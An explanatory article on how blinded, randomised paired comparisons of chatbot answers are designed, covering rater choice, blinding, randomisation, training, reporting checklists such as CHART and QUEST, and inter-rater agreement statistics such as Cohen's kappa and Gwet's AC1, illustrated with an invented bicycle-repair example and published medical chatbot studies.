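# Blinded, randomised comparison of paired chatbot answers: how raters are chosen, blinded and checked for agreement

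## What a blinded paired comparison of chatbot answers is

Blinded paired comparison is a method for finding out which of two answers to a question is better. Researchers put the same question to two sources, usually two chatbots or a chatbot and a human professional. They show both answers to raters (people or models that judge the answers) who do not know who or what wrote them, and they randomise which answer appears on the left. Each rater picks the better answer or calls a tie, and often adds scores and a written reason. The method combines paired comparison, which comes from psychology, with blinding, which comes from medicine. AI companies now use it to test language models, the systems that generate a chatbot's text, and use similar pairs to train them.

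### An invented example

Suppose a cyclist asks why her chain slips when she pedals hard uphill. One chatbot replies in sixty words that the chain is probably worn, that she can measure its stretch with a ruler, and that if it has stretched a lot she should replace both the chain and the rear sprockets. Another writes 250 words under headings, lists nine possible causes, and recommends putting a new chain on the old sprockets. That advice is wrong because a new chain tends to slip on worn sprockets.

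A researcher removes the chatbots' names, sets both answers in the same typeface and recruits three bicycle mechanics as raters. For each mechanic she flips a coin to decide which answer goes on the left. The mechanics work separately. Each one picks an answer, scores both from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for clarity, and writes a sentence of explanation. Afterwards the researcher matches the sides to the chatbots and gets this record:

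| Rater | Answer on the left | Preferred answer | Accuracy (short / long) | Clarity (short / long) | Written reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | Short | Short | 5 / 2 | 4 / 3 | "The other one sells her a chain that will still slip." |
| Bruno | Long | Short | 4 / 3 | 5 / 2 | "Nine causes is too many. It's the chain." |
| Carla | Short | Long | 4 / 4 | 3 / 4 | "More complete, and it mentions the gear cable." |

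The short answer wins by two votes to one. Amina and Bruno both chose it, although it appeared on opposite sides of the page for them, so its position probably does not explain their votes. Carla gave both answers the same score for accuracy. She seems to have missed the error about the sprockets and rewarded coverage. Nobody could have worked this out from her vote alone. To find out which chatbot is better in general, the researcher would need many more questions and probably more mechanics.

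### Why open-ended answers need judges

A computer cannot mark replies to the cyclist's question against an answer key, as it can a multiple-choice exam, because many different replies would serve her well. A reply can also be accurate but useless to someone who cannot follow it.

Professional work raises the same difficulty. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had practising lawyers judge legal documents written by a language model. It rejected case outcomes as a measure of quality because a strong brief may lose on bad facts and a weak one may win when the law plainly favours its side. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test built from work tasks in 44 occupations, used head-to-head comparison by experts as its main measure because the tasks were so hard to grade automatically. Experts in the relevant occupation read the request and its reference files,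 ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and justified the ranking in writing. A single comparison took over an hour on average.

Raters can also give each answer an absolute rating, which is a score for that answer by itself, like the mechanics' marks for accuracy. But one rater's 4 may be another's 3, and the same rater may grow stricter over an afternoon. In a paired comparison, the same rater judges both answers in one sitting. The result is only relative, however, so the winning answer may be excellent or just the better of two bad ones.

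A rubric is a list of criteria, written in advance, by which an answer gains or loses points. For the cyclist, an answer might gain two points for naming the worn chain, gain one for explaining how to measure it, and lose two for recommending a new chain on old sprockets. Yang and colleagues used rubrics that gave points for structure, style and substance and deducted them for invented facts or irrelevant material. Unlike a bare preference, rubric scores show where an answer lost points. But whoever writes the rubric has to foresee everything that matters, and raters can let their overall impression affect their score on each criterion (the halo effect). In the lawyers' study, paired comparisons matched the intended order of quality better than rubric scores did, though length complicates that finding.

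Paired comparisons also have a practical advantage when models start to get nearly everything right. A test with a fixed maximum score then stops separating the models, but Patwardhan and colleagues note that a win rate has no such ceiling, since researchers can always bring in a stronger opponent.

### Blinding and randomisation

The medical guideline on reporting randomised trials, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, defines blinding as withholding information about the assigned treatments from people whom that knowledge might influence. In a chatbot study, the information is who or what wrote each answer, and the people are chiefly the raters. Blinding analysts also matters, because an analyst who knows which column of data belongs to their preferred system can unintentionally choose an analysis that favours it. The guideline discourages using the label "double blind" alone. A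 survey of the researchers behind 200 trials with that label found 18 different combinations of people who had been blinded, so it is better to list who was blinded.

Things other than a brand name can also sway raters. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. The researchers had human raters check the scores of an LLM judge (a language model used as a rater) without showing them the evaluated model's identity, how the researchers had described it to the user, or the judge's scores.

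Removing the label does not always hide the source. In the GDPval comparisons, Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the filenames but left style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) went further and gave all the answers in their blinded stage a similar layout, length and style of language. This makes the source harder to guess, but it also removes differences that a real user would see and might care about.

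The medical evidence on how much blinding changes a trial's results is mixed. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a meta-analysis of well over a thousand trials, found that trials may overestimate a treatment's benefits when the people assessing outcomes know who received it, but rated the certainty of that finding as low. Some other investigations found no such effect, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which says that blinding matters most for outcomes that involve subjective judgement and hardly at all when the outcome is death. The quality of a chatbot's answer is a largely subjective outcome.

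Ben Shitrit and colleagues compared blinded with unblinded scores for language models' answers to physicians' questions, and found a median of 4 out of 5 in both stages. This is weaker evidence against blinding than it looks, because the stages differed in more than blinding. They used different questions, and in the unblinded stage the physicians had questioned the models themselves.

Randomisation means assigning by chance. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* likens the simplest form to a coin toss but advises against using actual coins; researchers normally use a computer. In a drug trial, randomisation determines which patients get the drug, so that the groups are comparable. In a paired comparison, every rater sees both answers, and randomisation determines only their positions. Raters may still have position bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears,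 but both answers benefit from it about equally. If a rater picks the left-hand answer 60% of the time when two answers are equally good, each answer will still win about half of a long series of comparisons, because each appears on the left about half the time.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of raters' judgements. Inter-rater reliability is high when different raters judge the same answers similarly, and intra-rater reliability is high when one rater judges the same answers similarly on two occasions. Judgements are valid if they reflect the quality the researchers set out to measure.

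If the three mechanics compared answers to 100 questions and all picked the longer answer every time without noticing, they would agree on every question. They would also make the same choices next month, so both kinds of reliability would be perfect. But if the longer answer were the more accurate one on exactly 50 of the questions, their votes would carry no information about accuracy, and a word counter would have produced the same result. Randomising which side each answer appears on would not expose the problem, because an answer's position doesn't change its length. Blinding would not expose it either, because the mechanics can still see how long each answer is.

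A milder version of this may have happened among the lawyers. Most of the documents that Yang and colleagues had designed to be better were also longer, so they collected 300 more judgements on pairs in which they had reversed which document was longer. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the better documents' advantage over chance, assuming that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it. They do not call all of this bias, because a thorough legal analysis may have to be long.

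Satisfaction can also be a poor guide to quality. In the study by Ben Shitrit and colleagues, physicians' satisfaction scores did not correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the literature that the answers cited. The study did not assess clinical correctness, and citations are only a stand-in for it, but a physician who relies on an answer would presumably want its references to be right.

Reliability also depends on what raters are asked. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, raters at three levels of experience judged physicians' and a chatbot's answers to questions about drug treatment. They agreed almost perfectly on which answer was better, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.943 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They agreed much less on whether an answer contained factual errors, with an alpha of 0.486.

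Low agreement is a problem in itself, because random votes cannot measure anything. But raters can also disagree because they want different things from an answer. Bruno wanted a quick diagnosis and Carla wanted full coverage, and more training would not necessarily make them agree.

### Where the method comes from

The theory of paired comparison goes back to 1927, when the Chicago psychologist Louis L. Thurstone showed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* how to turn judgements such as "this one is better" into a measurement. Psychologists of his day studied perception by having people lift two weights and say which was heavier. Thurstone recalled in *The Measurement of Value* that he found it more interesting to ask his students which of two offences was more serious, or which of two nationalities they would rather associate with. These questions had no physical measurement to check the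 answers against, so the scale had to be derived from the judgements themselves.

Thurstone started from the idea that people judge inconsistently. Someone who looks at the same handwriting sample several times will not see exactly the same degree of excellence each time; their impressions vary around a most common value. The better of two samples will look better nearly every time if they are far apart in quality, but the worse one will sometimes come out ahead if they are close. The share of "better" votes therefore indicates the distance between them. An even split puts the two samples at the same point on the scale, 55% puts them slightly apart, and 99% puts them far apart, though Thurstone cautioned that shares of 99% and 55% are not equally reliable as measurements. Later models for ranking chatbots use much the same idea.

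Thurstone attached two conditions to the law, and both still matter. First, researchers must specify the attribute they are comparing, such as weight or excellence. A study that asks only which answer is "better" leaves each rater to decide what that means. Second, he developed the law for one person judging the same pair many times, and thought it safe to extend to a group only if the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular features. Suppose half the raters strongly prefer long answers and the other half strongly dislike them. When a long answer is compared with a short one, the vote will come out even, as if the raters found the two equally good, although every rater has a clear preference.

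*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* credits the first use of blinding in an experiment to Benjamin Franklin. He blindfolded people so that they could not tell when he was applying mesmerism, a fashionable eighteenth-century healing technique, and so showed that it was a sham.

The British trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, published in 1948, combined random assignment with blinded assessment. *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* (Crofton, 2004) describes the procedure from Crofton's experience as a coordinator at one of the hospitals. When a patient qualified, staff opened the next numbered envelope, which held a card marked S for streptomycin or C for control. Random numbers determined the order of the cards. Three specialists then graded the patients' monthly chest X-rays without knowing who had received the drug. This procedure closely resembles the three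 mechanics, except that the specialists settled their disagreements by discussion. Discussion is a sensible way to reach a verdict, but it leaves no record of how far the specialists disagreed unless someone writes down their separate grades first.

Developers of language models began to use paired preferences for training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the output they prefer from each pair a model produces, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. A newer technique, direct preference optimisation, trains on the pairs without a separate scoring model. Both techniques are now standard, as Yang and colleagues note.

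### What depends on the results

Flaws in the votes can have the widest effect when the votes are used to train a model. If raters prefer longer answers just because they are longer, training on their choices pushes the model towards long-winded answers, including in conversations that no rater sees.

Blinded paired comparisons also feed public rankings, which people may consult when choosing a product. For its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gives models the GDPval tasks and uses blind pairwise comparisons to rank them by Elo, the rating system used in chess.

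Claims that AI matches human professionals also rely on this method. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that the best models were approaching industry experts in the quality of their work, meaning that experts had judged 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1 to be as good as or better than a human professional's. Updated results put the top model at roughly 74%. These figures depend on how reliable the comparisons are, and on average two experts who judged the same work agreed 71% of the time.

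Safety claims can rest on similar judgements. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that a new version of GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses than the older GPT-4o in difficult conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance. Those figures came from psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 responses and agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether the reviewers knew which model had written each response.

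## How published studies recruit, assign and blind their raters

Published chatbot evaluations often don't report whether the raters knew where the answers came from. In *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) reviewed 142 medical studies in which people judged the output of language models. Of these, 41 (29%) reported that their raters were blinded, 20 (14%) used unblinded raters, and 80 (56%) gave no information. Some of those 80 may have used blinded raters without reporting it, so the true share of studies with blinded raters could be anywhere from 29% to about 85%.

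Other reviews found similar gaps. *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes* covers 24 studies. Six teams fully hid the source from raters, four did so partly, and fourteen either did not or did not say. Ten reported a statistic for agreement between raters, and five described only a procedure such as discussion. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (Ye, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) summarises two larger reviews. In one, of 137 studies, authors often described blinding poorly or not at all. In the other, reviewers judged only 40 of 168 studies (23.8%) to have a low overall risk of bias, although they used a scale that fits chatbot evaluations poorly. Tam and colleagues do not report how many teams randomised the order of the answers.

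Five studies of medical chatbots show how much practice varies. *Exploring LLM-based chatbot effectiveness in answering questions* (Smyth and Tsichlaki, 2026) covers orthognathic treatment, which corrects jaw position. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* (Gu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers painful nerve damage (neuropathy) from diabetes. *Evaluating search-enabled large language model interfaces for mpox public health consultation* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers mpox, a viral infection. *Quality, Empathy, and Readability of AI Chatbot Responses to the Survivorship Needs* (Jafarnia, Haff and colleagues, 2026) takes its questions from the concerns of young people with melanoma, a skin cancer. *GPT-based chatbot tools are still unreliable* (Bortoli, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) covers infections around artificial joints.

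All five teams asked raters to score each answer rather than say which of two they preferred. The teams faced the same design decisions as in a paired comparison, except for which answer to show on the left and which on the right. In the table, agreement is a kappa (agreement beyond chance) or an intraclass correlation (ICC, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers). Both equal 1 when raters agree perfectly.

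| Study | Answers | Raters | Source hidden | Order of answers | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and Tsichlaki | 60 from 3 chatbots | A consultant orthodontist and a second researcher | Yes | Random | 0.73 to 0.81 |
| Gu and colleagues | 300 from 5 chatbots | Four pain physicians and a nurse | Yes | Random | 0.87 to 0.88 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 312 from 6 chatbots | Two physicians and three nurses | Yes | Grouped by question, not randomised | In a supplement |
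| Jafarnia and colleagues | 75 from 3 chatbots | Two physicians for quality, two medical students for empathy | Not described | Not described | Not calculated |
| Bortoli and colleagues | 90 from 3 chatbots | Three surgeons and two infectious disease physicians | Yes | Random within each question | 0.19 |

### Choosing the raters

The right rater depends on what the study measures. Ye and colleagues note that a doctor's rating of empathy may differ from a patient's, while patients usually lack the knowledge to judge medical accuracy. Jafarnia and colleagues divided the work roughly this way, but used medical students in place of patients. The students were probably close to the patients in age, but their training may have changed how they read an answer.

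Many researchers never ask the intended readers to rate the answers. In 18 of the 24 diabetes studies, only health professionals rated materials meant for patients. Three teams added patients or members of the public as raters.

Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, are cheaper than experts and easier to recruit in large numbers. Tam and colleagues describe one team that used them to judge 2,995 sentences and needed seven ratings for each because it had little control over the workers' reading age or language skills. Teams that used lay raters generally recruited more people but asked them about fewer qualities.

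Experts do not necessarily agree with one another. In the joint-infection study, raters with more than seven years' experience agreed less (ICC 0.09) than their junior colleagues (0.25). With only five raters in total, one person who scored unusually could produce that gap. The CHART Collaborative (2025), in *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies*, raises another possibility, that experts judge answers by their own practice rather than by the guideline the study uses as its standard.

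Raters should also have no part in producing the material they judge. Gu and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues kept their raters away from the chatbots, so no rater had seen an answer labelled with the chatbot's name. In the study by Bortoli and colleagues, the five raters wrote the questions and jointly rated their difficulty. A separate researcher collected the answers, but the raters may already have had firm ideas about what a good answer should contain.

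### How many raters, and who judges what

Tam and colleagues found that studies of clinical decision support, where a mistake can directly affect a patient's treatment, had a median of two raters. This was the lowest median of any main type of application, perhaps because qualified raters are expensive. The median was three for questions from patients and four for patient education. Studies with more raters tended to include fewer answers.

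With only one rater, readers can't separate the quality of an answer from that rater's taste. A second rater can reveal disagreement, but not which rater is unusual. An odd number of raters can settle a yes-or-no question by majority. Zheng and colleagues classified an answer as unsafe if at least three of their five raters called it unsafe. They warn that the remaining answers were not all unanimously rated safe, since one or two raters may have objected.

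In the simplest arrangement, every rater judges every answer. A strict rater then marks down all the chatbots, so strictness can't favour one of them. The drawback is the workload. In *Four general‐purpose large language models*, three knee surgeons each scored 80 answers on 13 qualities, or 1,040 scores each. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, 31 clinicians each rated 30 summaries, and two more dropped out because of login problems or lack of time.

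If there are too many answers for every rater to judge, researchers can divide them among the raters. They should still give some answers to several raters, because agreement can only be calculated on answers that more than one person has rated.

Collecting more ratings or more answers does not make up for having too few questions. Jafarnia and colleagues had 75 answers, but these came from only five questions, each put to every chatbot five times. Xiao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological support for depression and anxiety across chronic illness contexts*, were more careful. They put 20 scenarios to three chatbots twice, which gave 120 answers, but compared the chatbots using only the 60 from the first round. They used the second round to test whether each chatbot answered consistently.

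### Training and pilot scoring

Training gives raters a shared understanding of the scale. In the neuropathy study, the five reviewers practised on 25 answers, which the five chatbots had given to five questions outside the main set. Each reviewer scored the answers alone, and then the group discussed their disagreements. One aim was to separate incomplete answers from dangerous ones. An answer counted as unsafe only if there was a specific and plausible way it could cause harm, such as by advising someone to soak a numb foot in warm water. Gu and colleagues excluded the practice scores from their results.

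The reviewers then scored all 300 real answers independently. The researchers locked these scores and calculated agreement from them before the reviewers met to settle their differences. Agreement calculated after such a meeting would mostly reflect the consensus reached there. The final comparison of chatbots used the settled scores. Xiao and colleagues followed the same order.

Bortoli and colleagues describe no practice round for their joint-infection study, and their raters barely agreed, with an ICC of 0.19. The neuropathy study by Gu and colleagues reported figures of about 0.88. Training may not fully explain the difference, because the studies used different chatbots and questions, and Gu and colleagues gave their reviewers much more specific criteria. For one measure, those reviewers checked each answer for six points fixed in advance and scored each point 0, 1 or 2. The joint-infection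 raters gave general scores for focus, accuracy and completeness, on a scale from "insufficient" to "excellent". To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to assign raters at random to receive it or not, and then have both groups score the same answers.

Training can also produce agreement by teaching raters to share the researchers' opinions. That is reasonable when raters need to apply a medical guideline consistently, but less so when researchers want to find out which answer people prefer, because training may change that preference.

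Jafarnia and colleagues had their raters meet beforehand to align their use of the scales, but calculated no reliability statistic. They argued that reliability estimates from two raters per measure could be unstable and misleading, and averaged the two scores instead. Averaging reduces the effect of one rater's quirks but doesn't show how much the two raters differed. Two raters are enough to calculate agreement, as Smyth and Tsichlaki did, and a confidence interval can show how uncertain the estimate is. Xiao and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.84 for their two raters, with a confidence interval from 0.77 to 0.90.

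For four of the five questions in the melanoma study, the published table gives Copilot and Gemini identical average empathy scores and standard deviations on both halves of the empathy scale. This looks more like a copying error than a coincidence. Calculating the missing agreement statistic would have meant going back to the individual ratings, where someone might have noticed the duplication.

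### What to randomise

**Questions.** Most of the five teams chose their questions by judgement rather than at random. Gu and colleagues reduced 118 candidate questions to 60, and Zheng and colleagues ended with 52 spread over 12 topics. Deliberate selection makes sure that rare but dangerous situations appear, whereas random selection from a large pool prevents researchers from choosing questions that happen to suit one chatbot. Percentages based on deliberately selected questions also don't describe what patients would typically meet. Gu and colleagues report that 9.3% of answers were unsafe or potentially unsafe, but this may not match the rate in real conversations.

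Six chatbots can form 15 pairs. If raters cannot judge every pair for every question, researchers should choose the pairs at random, because otherwise one chatbot may be compared mostly with weak ones. When a chatbot has produced several answers to the same question, Ye and colleagues warn that picking the best one misrepresents its usual performance. Researchers can instead pick one at random or always keep the first complete answer, as Gu and colleagues did.

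Researchers need to randomise which chatbot's answer appears on the left separately for each rater and question. A single coin toss for the whole study would put one chatbot on the left throughout, so position bias would always help it or always hurt it. Separate tosses can still give an uneven split in a small study. With ten questions, about one study in nine would have the same chatbot on the left at least eight times. Researchers can avoid this by giving each chatbot five left-hand and five right-hand placements in shuffled order.

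The order of the answers within a question raises the same issue in studies with absolute ratings. Bortoli and colleagues randomised the order of the three answers to each question, but Zheng and colleagues did not formally randomise the order of their six. If the same chatbot always came first, any effect of coming first would have applied to all 52 of its answers, and averaging over questions would not remove it. The same raters later reviewed the unsafe answers for severity in random order.

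**Order of items.** Raters get tired, and their standards shift as they see more answers. Smyth and Tsichlaki used a random number generator to shuffle all 60 answers into a single sequence, so that no chatbot's answers were concentrated at the end. Giving each rater a different sequence also helps. If every rater sees the same ten answers last, fatigue affects the ratings of those ten most, and adding raters won't fix it.

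A new order also helps test intra-rater reliability. Four weeks after the first round, Smyth and Tsichlaki had the orthodontist rescore 20 of the answers in a new random order. The delay gave the orthodontist time to forget the original scores, and the new order removed a cue for remembering them. The kappas between the two rounds were 0.69 for accuracy, 0.80 for reliability of the information and 0.75 for overall quality.

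Oddly, the orthodontist's agreement with the second researcher on accuracy was higher, at 0.81. This may just reflect the small sample of 20 answers that the orthodontist scored twice. Gemini's refusal to answer three questions may also have contributed, because the researchers had decided in advance to give refusals the lowest accuracy score. Raters who followed that rule would agree on those three answers, which may not have been among the 20.

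Random assignment of raters matters only when each person judges just some of the questions. Suppose Bruno, the mechanic who likes short answers, judges all the questions about chains, while Carla, who likes thorough ones, judges all those about brakes. A chatbot that writes briefly will then seem to know more about chains. Assigning questions to mechanics at random prevents this link between a rater's taste and the topic.

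### What to hide, and from whom

Researchers normally replace each chatbot's name with a code. Zheng and colleagues, for example, labelled their chatbots Model 1 to Model 6. If each code refers to the same chatbot throughout a study, a rater who has liked ten answers from Model 3 may expect to like the eleventh. Giving every answer a new code prevents this.

Someone other than the raters must also hold the key to the codes. In the mpox study, a nurse who did not score the answers prepared them, and the team stored the key separately. *Evaluation of AI Chatbot Responses to a Standardized Patient Query* is less clear. It lists one neurologist among seven raters "all blinded to chatbot identities", but a few lines later states that the same neurologist was not blinded, having helped to prepare and code the answers.

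Raters may recognise a chatbot that names itself or opens every answer in the same way. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, a study of bone stress injuries, deleted the introductory and concluding phrases typical of each model. Refusals are harder to disguise. Smyth and Tsichlaki copied the answers word for word, and only Gemini refused any questions, so a rater who knew its style of refusal could have recognised it.

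**Citations.** The bone-injury researchers also removed the reference lists, since these could reveal which model wrote an answer. Zheng and colleagues had to keep information about sources because their raters were scoring it. Removing citations can therefore remove part of what a study is meant to measure. In the orthognathic study, Copilot's biggest lead over ChatGPT was on the reliability of its information (4.20 against 2.55 out of 5). Smyth and Tsichlaki link this lead partly to Copilot's use of sources.

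**Formatting and length.** Using one typeface for all answers has no drawback. Standardising headings and bullet points does more to hide which chatbot wrote each answer. Rewriting the answers to the same length hides this better still, but raters then judge text that no chatbot wrote. *Patient Facing AI Chatbots in Digital Orthodontic Education* did none of this and left all 160 answers as the chatbots had produced them. Unedited answers suit a study of what patients see, but standard formatting is easier to defend in a study of whether the medical content is correct.

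Whoever edits the answers can also introduce bias, for example by tidying one chatbot's more carefully than the other's. Zheng and colleagues reduced this risk by writing the cleaning rules in advance and checking the edited answers against the originals.

**Other raters' scores.** Raters who can see each other's scores may copy a senior colleague. Bortoli and colleagues had their raters work in separate settings, and Jafarnia and colleagues hid each rater's scores from the others until everyone had finished. Both methods kept the judgements independent. Hiding the chatbot's name is a separate protection, which Jafarnia and colleagues do not describe using.

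An analyst can be blinded by working on a file that labels the systems only as A and B, and learning their names after deciding on exclusions and statistical tests. In Smyth and Tsichlaki's study, Gemini's three refusals were scored as 1, which gave it an average accuracy of 4.10, the lowest of the three chatbots. Excluding the refusals would raise its average to about 4.65, marginally above Copilot's 4.63 and ChatGPT's 4.53. None of these differences is large enough to be statistically convincing, but this one defensible decision would move Gemini from last place to first. Smyth and Tsichlaki fixed the rule for refusals beforehand, so they couldn't choose it to favour a particular chatbot. Hiding which system had refused would also have protected against that bias.

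Even careful blinding may fail. Gu and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both say they could not guarantee blinding, because an answer's wording or structure might reveal its source. Researchers can test blinding by asking raters to guess each answer's source, but few of these teams mention this test.

Bortoli and colleagues took a different precaution and recorded the raters' expectations before they saw any answers. Three of the five expected no difference between the chatbots, and two expected ChatGPT 4.0 to do best. ChatGPT 4.0 averaged 38.7 out of 60, compared with 38.6 for ChatGPT 3.5 and 35.4 for BingChat, with no statistically significant difference overall. There is therefore little reason to suspect that the two raters' expectations biased the scores.

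The raters had also expected the chatbots to do better on diagnosis than on treatment. Scores for diagnosis were slightly higher (38.5 against 36.7), but again the difference was not significant. Hiding the chatbots' names could not have prevented this expectation from biasing the scores, because the raters could tell from each question whether it was about diagnosis or treatment.

### What CHART and QUEST ask for

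CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, is a checklist for reporting studies that test chatbots on health advice. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the checklist was developed with a survey of 531 people and a panel of 48. The EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines, lists the guideline as published simultaneously in six journals.

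The CHART checklist has 12 items divided into 39 subitems. Authors should describe how they evaluated the answers, the number and expertise of the raters, whether patients or the public took part, and whether the raters knew which chatbot they were assessing. They should also explain their sample size and name their performance measures, but CHART does not recommend any particular measure.

CHART's requirements are for reporting, not for design. The CHART Collaborative illustrates the item on blinding with an invented sentence in which the authors say they were not blinded, which is enough to meet the requirement. The Collaborative says that its examples are not models of good methodology. No subitem covers the order of answers, left-right position, the training of raters or the blinding of analysts. Zheng and colleagues reported more than the checklist requires when they disclosed that they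 had not randomised the order. CHART also does not cover randomised controlled trials.

The Collaborative suggests demonstrating that blinding worked by measuring how closely raters agree, or by including answers deliberately made better or worse and seeing how raters score them. Both are useful checks on the raters, but neither shows whether they recognised the source. Raters might agree closely because they all recognised ChatGPT and liked it. Ye and colleagues propose asking raters whether they can identify the AI-written answer.

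With their own tool, a reviewer does assess study design, rating the risk of bias as low, high or unclear in nine areas, including how raters are chosen and blinded. The reviewer should rate an area "unclear" if information is missing, so the 80 studies with no information on blinding in the review by Tam and colleagues would presumably get that rating for blinding. In a pilot test on 16 studies, pairs of reviewers agreed on 86.1% of ratings, with a kappa of 0.70.

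Tam and colleagues used their review to build QUEST, a framework whose letters stand for five things raters should assess: how good the information is, whether the answer shows understanding and sound reasoning, how clearly and kindly it is written, whether it could do harm, and how far users can trust it. They recommend six raters and at least 130 answers for clinical uses, and four raters and 100 answers for medical education. They took the numbers of answers from the upper range used in earlier studies, rather than calculating how many a study needs to detect a given difference. Their advice on raters is slightly inconsistent, because a worked example about an emergency department gives the minimum as seven.

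All raters should receive training. In the worked example, they train for two hours, score ten outputs, discuss their differences and revise the instructions before the main evaluation. More generally, Tam and colleagues recommend retraining raters and repeating the scoring until agreement is good enough, for example a kappa of 0.7. But if raters score the same answers again, kappa may rise partly because they remember the discussion. Gu and colleagues avoided this by practising on answers they never used again.

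Tam and colleagues also recommend blinding raters and documenting how they were blinded. The framework's three phases (planning, implementation and adjudication, and scoring and review) include no instructions for randomising the order of answers or making their format uniform. QUEST produces a separate score for each quality but does not specify how to combine them. The knee surgeons' study used an adapted version and averaged the scores for all 13 qualities into a final score. Under that rule, an answer with the worst possible score for harm and perfect scores for the other 12 qualities would average 4.7 out of 5.

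## How agreement between raters is measured

Percentage agreement is the share of questions on which two raters give the same verdict. If Amina and Bruno, two of the mechanics in the invented example, chose the same answer for 70 out of 100 questions, their agreement would be 70%. Two people choosing by coin toss would agree on about 50. If the mechanics could also call a tie, and picked among the three options at random, they would agree on only about 33, so 70% would be further above chance. Most other measures correct for chance agreement, and they differ mainly in how they define it.

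Raters agree by chance more often when researchers count close scores as agreement. Suppose two raters score answers from 1 to 5, and scores within one point of each other count as agreeing. Of the 25 possible pairs of scores, 5 are identical and 8 are one point apart, so raters who choose uniformly at random agree 52% of the time (13 of 25). Real raters tend to avoid the bottom of the scale. If both use only 3, 4 and 5, random scoring gives 78% agreement (7 of 9 pairs), and if both use only 4 and 5, they always agree.

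### Cohen's kappa and the prevalence problem

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures how far two raters get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what the raters would reach if each accepted answers at their own rate but judged independently of the other. If both accept 70% of answers, they will both accept 49% by chance (0.7 × 0.7) and both reject 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so the expected agreement is 58%. If they actually agree on 79%, kappa is (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

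Kappa can be low even when raters agree often, if nearly all the answers get the same verdict. In the table, two raters judge two sets of 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and they agree on 90 answers in each set.

| | Mostly acceptable answers | Evenly mixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "acceptable" | 90 | 45 |
| Only the first rater says "acceptable" | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second rater says "acceptable" | 5 | 5 |
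| Both say "unacceptable" | 0 | 45 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement (Cohen) | 90.5% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

In the first set, each rater accepts 95% of the answers, so chance would produce 90.5% agreement (0.95² + 0.05²). The observed 90% is slightly lower, which makes kappa negative. In the second set, each rater accepts half the answers, so chance would produce 50% agreement, and the same observed 90% gives a kappa of 0.80.

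The 90% is how often the two raters gave the same verdict, while kappa reflects whether they singled out the same answers. In the first set, each rater rejected five answers, with none in common, so the pair would be useless for finding bad answers. 90% is the lowest agreement possible when two raters each reject 5% of the answers.

Prevalence-adjusted kappa replaces the expected agreement with 50%, whatever the raters' habits. For two possible verdicts the formula is:

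prevalence-adjusted kappa = 2 × observed agreement − 1

This is the percentage agreement rescaled so that 50% becomes 0. It is convenient for comparing sets of answers with different shares of bad ones, but it doesn't show whether the raters rejected the same answers.

A kappa based on only a few rejections is also very unstable. If the two raters in the first set had agreed on one of their five rejections, kappa would have been 0.16 instead of −0.05, and if they had agreed on two, it would have been 0.37.

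### The dispute over Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as a remedy for low kappas like the one in the first set. He assumed that raters are certain about some items and guess, as if by tossing a coin, about others. Only the guesses can produce lucky agreement, and a lopsided set of verdicts suggests that there was little guessing. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different expected agreement, which for two verdicts is:

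expected agreement (AC1) = 2 × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the average share of "acceptable" verdicts. In the first set, p is 0.95, so the expected agreement is only 9.5% and AC1 is 0.89.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend using AC1 in all cases. They had three people classify 57 medical trials. On whether each trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, all three agreed for 84% of the trials, but kappa was 0.04, with a confidence interval from −1 to 1. AC1 was 0.88, which Zec and colleagues considered much more plausible.

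The counts give some support to the low kappa. One rater never chose "community", another chose it four times and the third six times. The three were unanimous on 48 trials, so those ten ratings must all have been given to the other nine, and only one trial can have received two of them. The raters therefore agreed about the ordinary trials but almost never about the unusual ones. On a separate question about trial design, kappa was 0.23 and AC1 was 0.78. Zec and colleagues say that the raters lacked the expertise to recognise the less common designs, which is the kind of weakness a low kappa should reveal.

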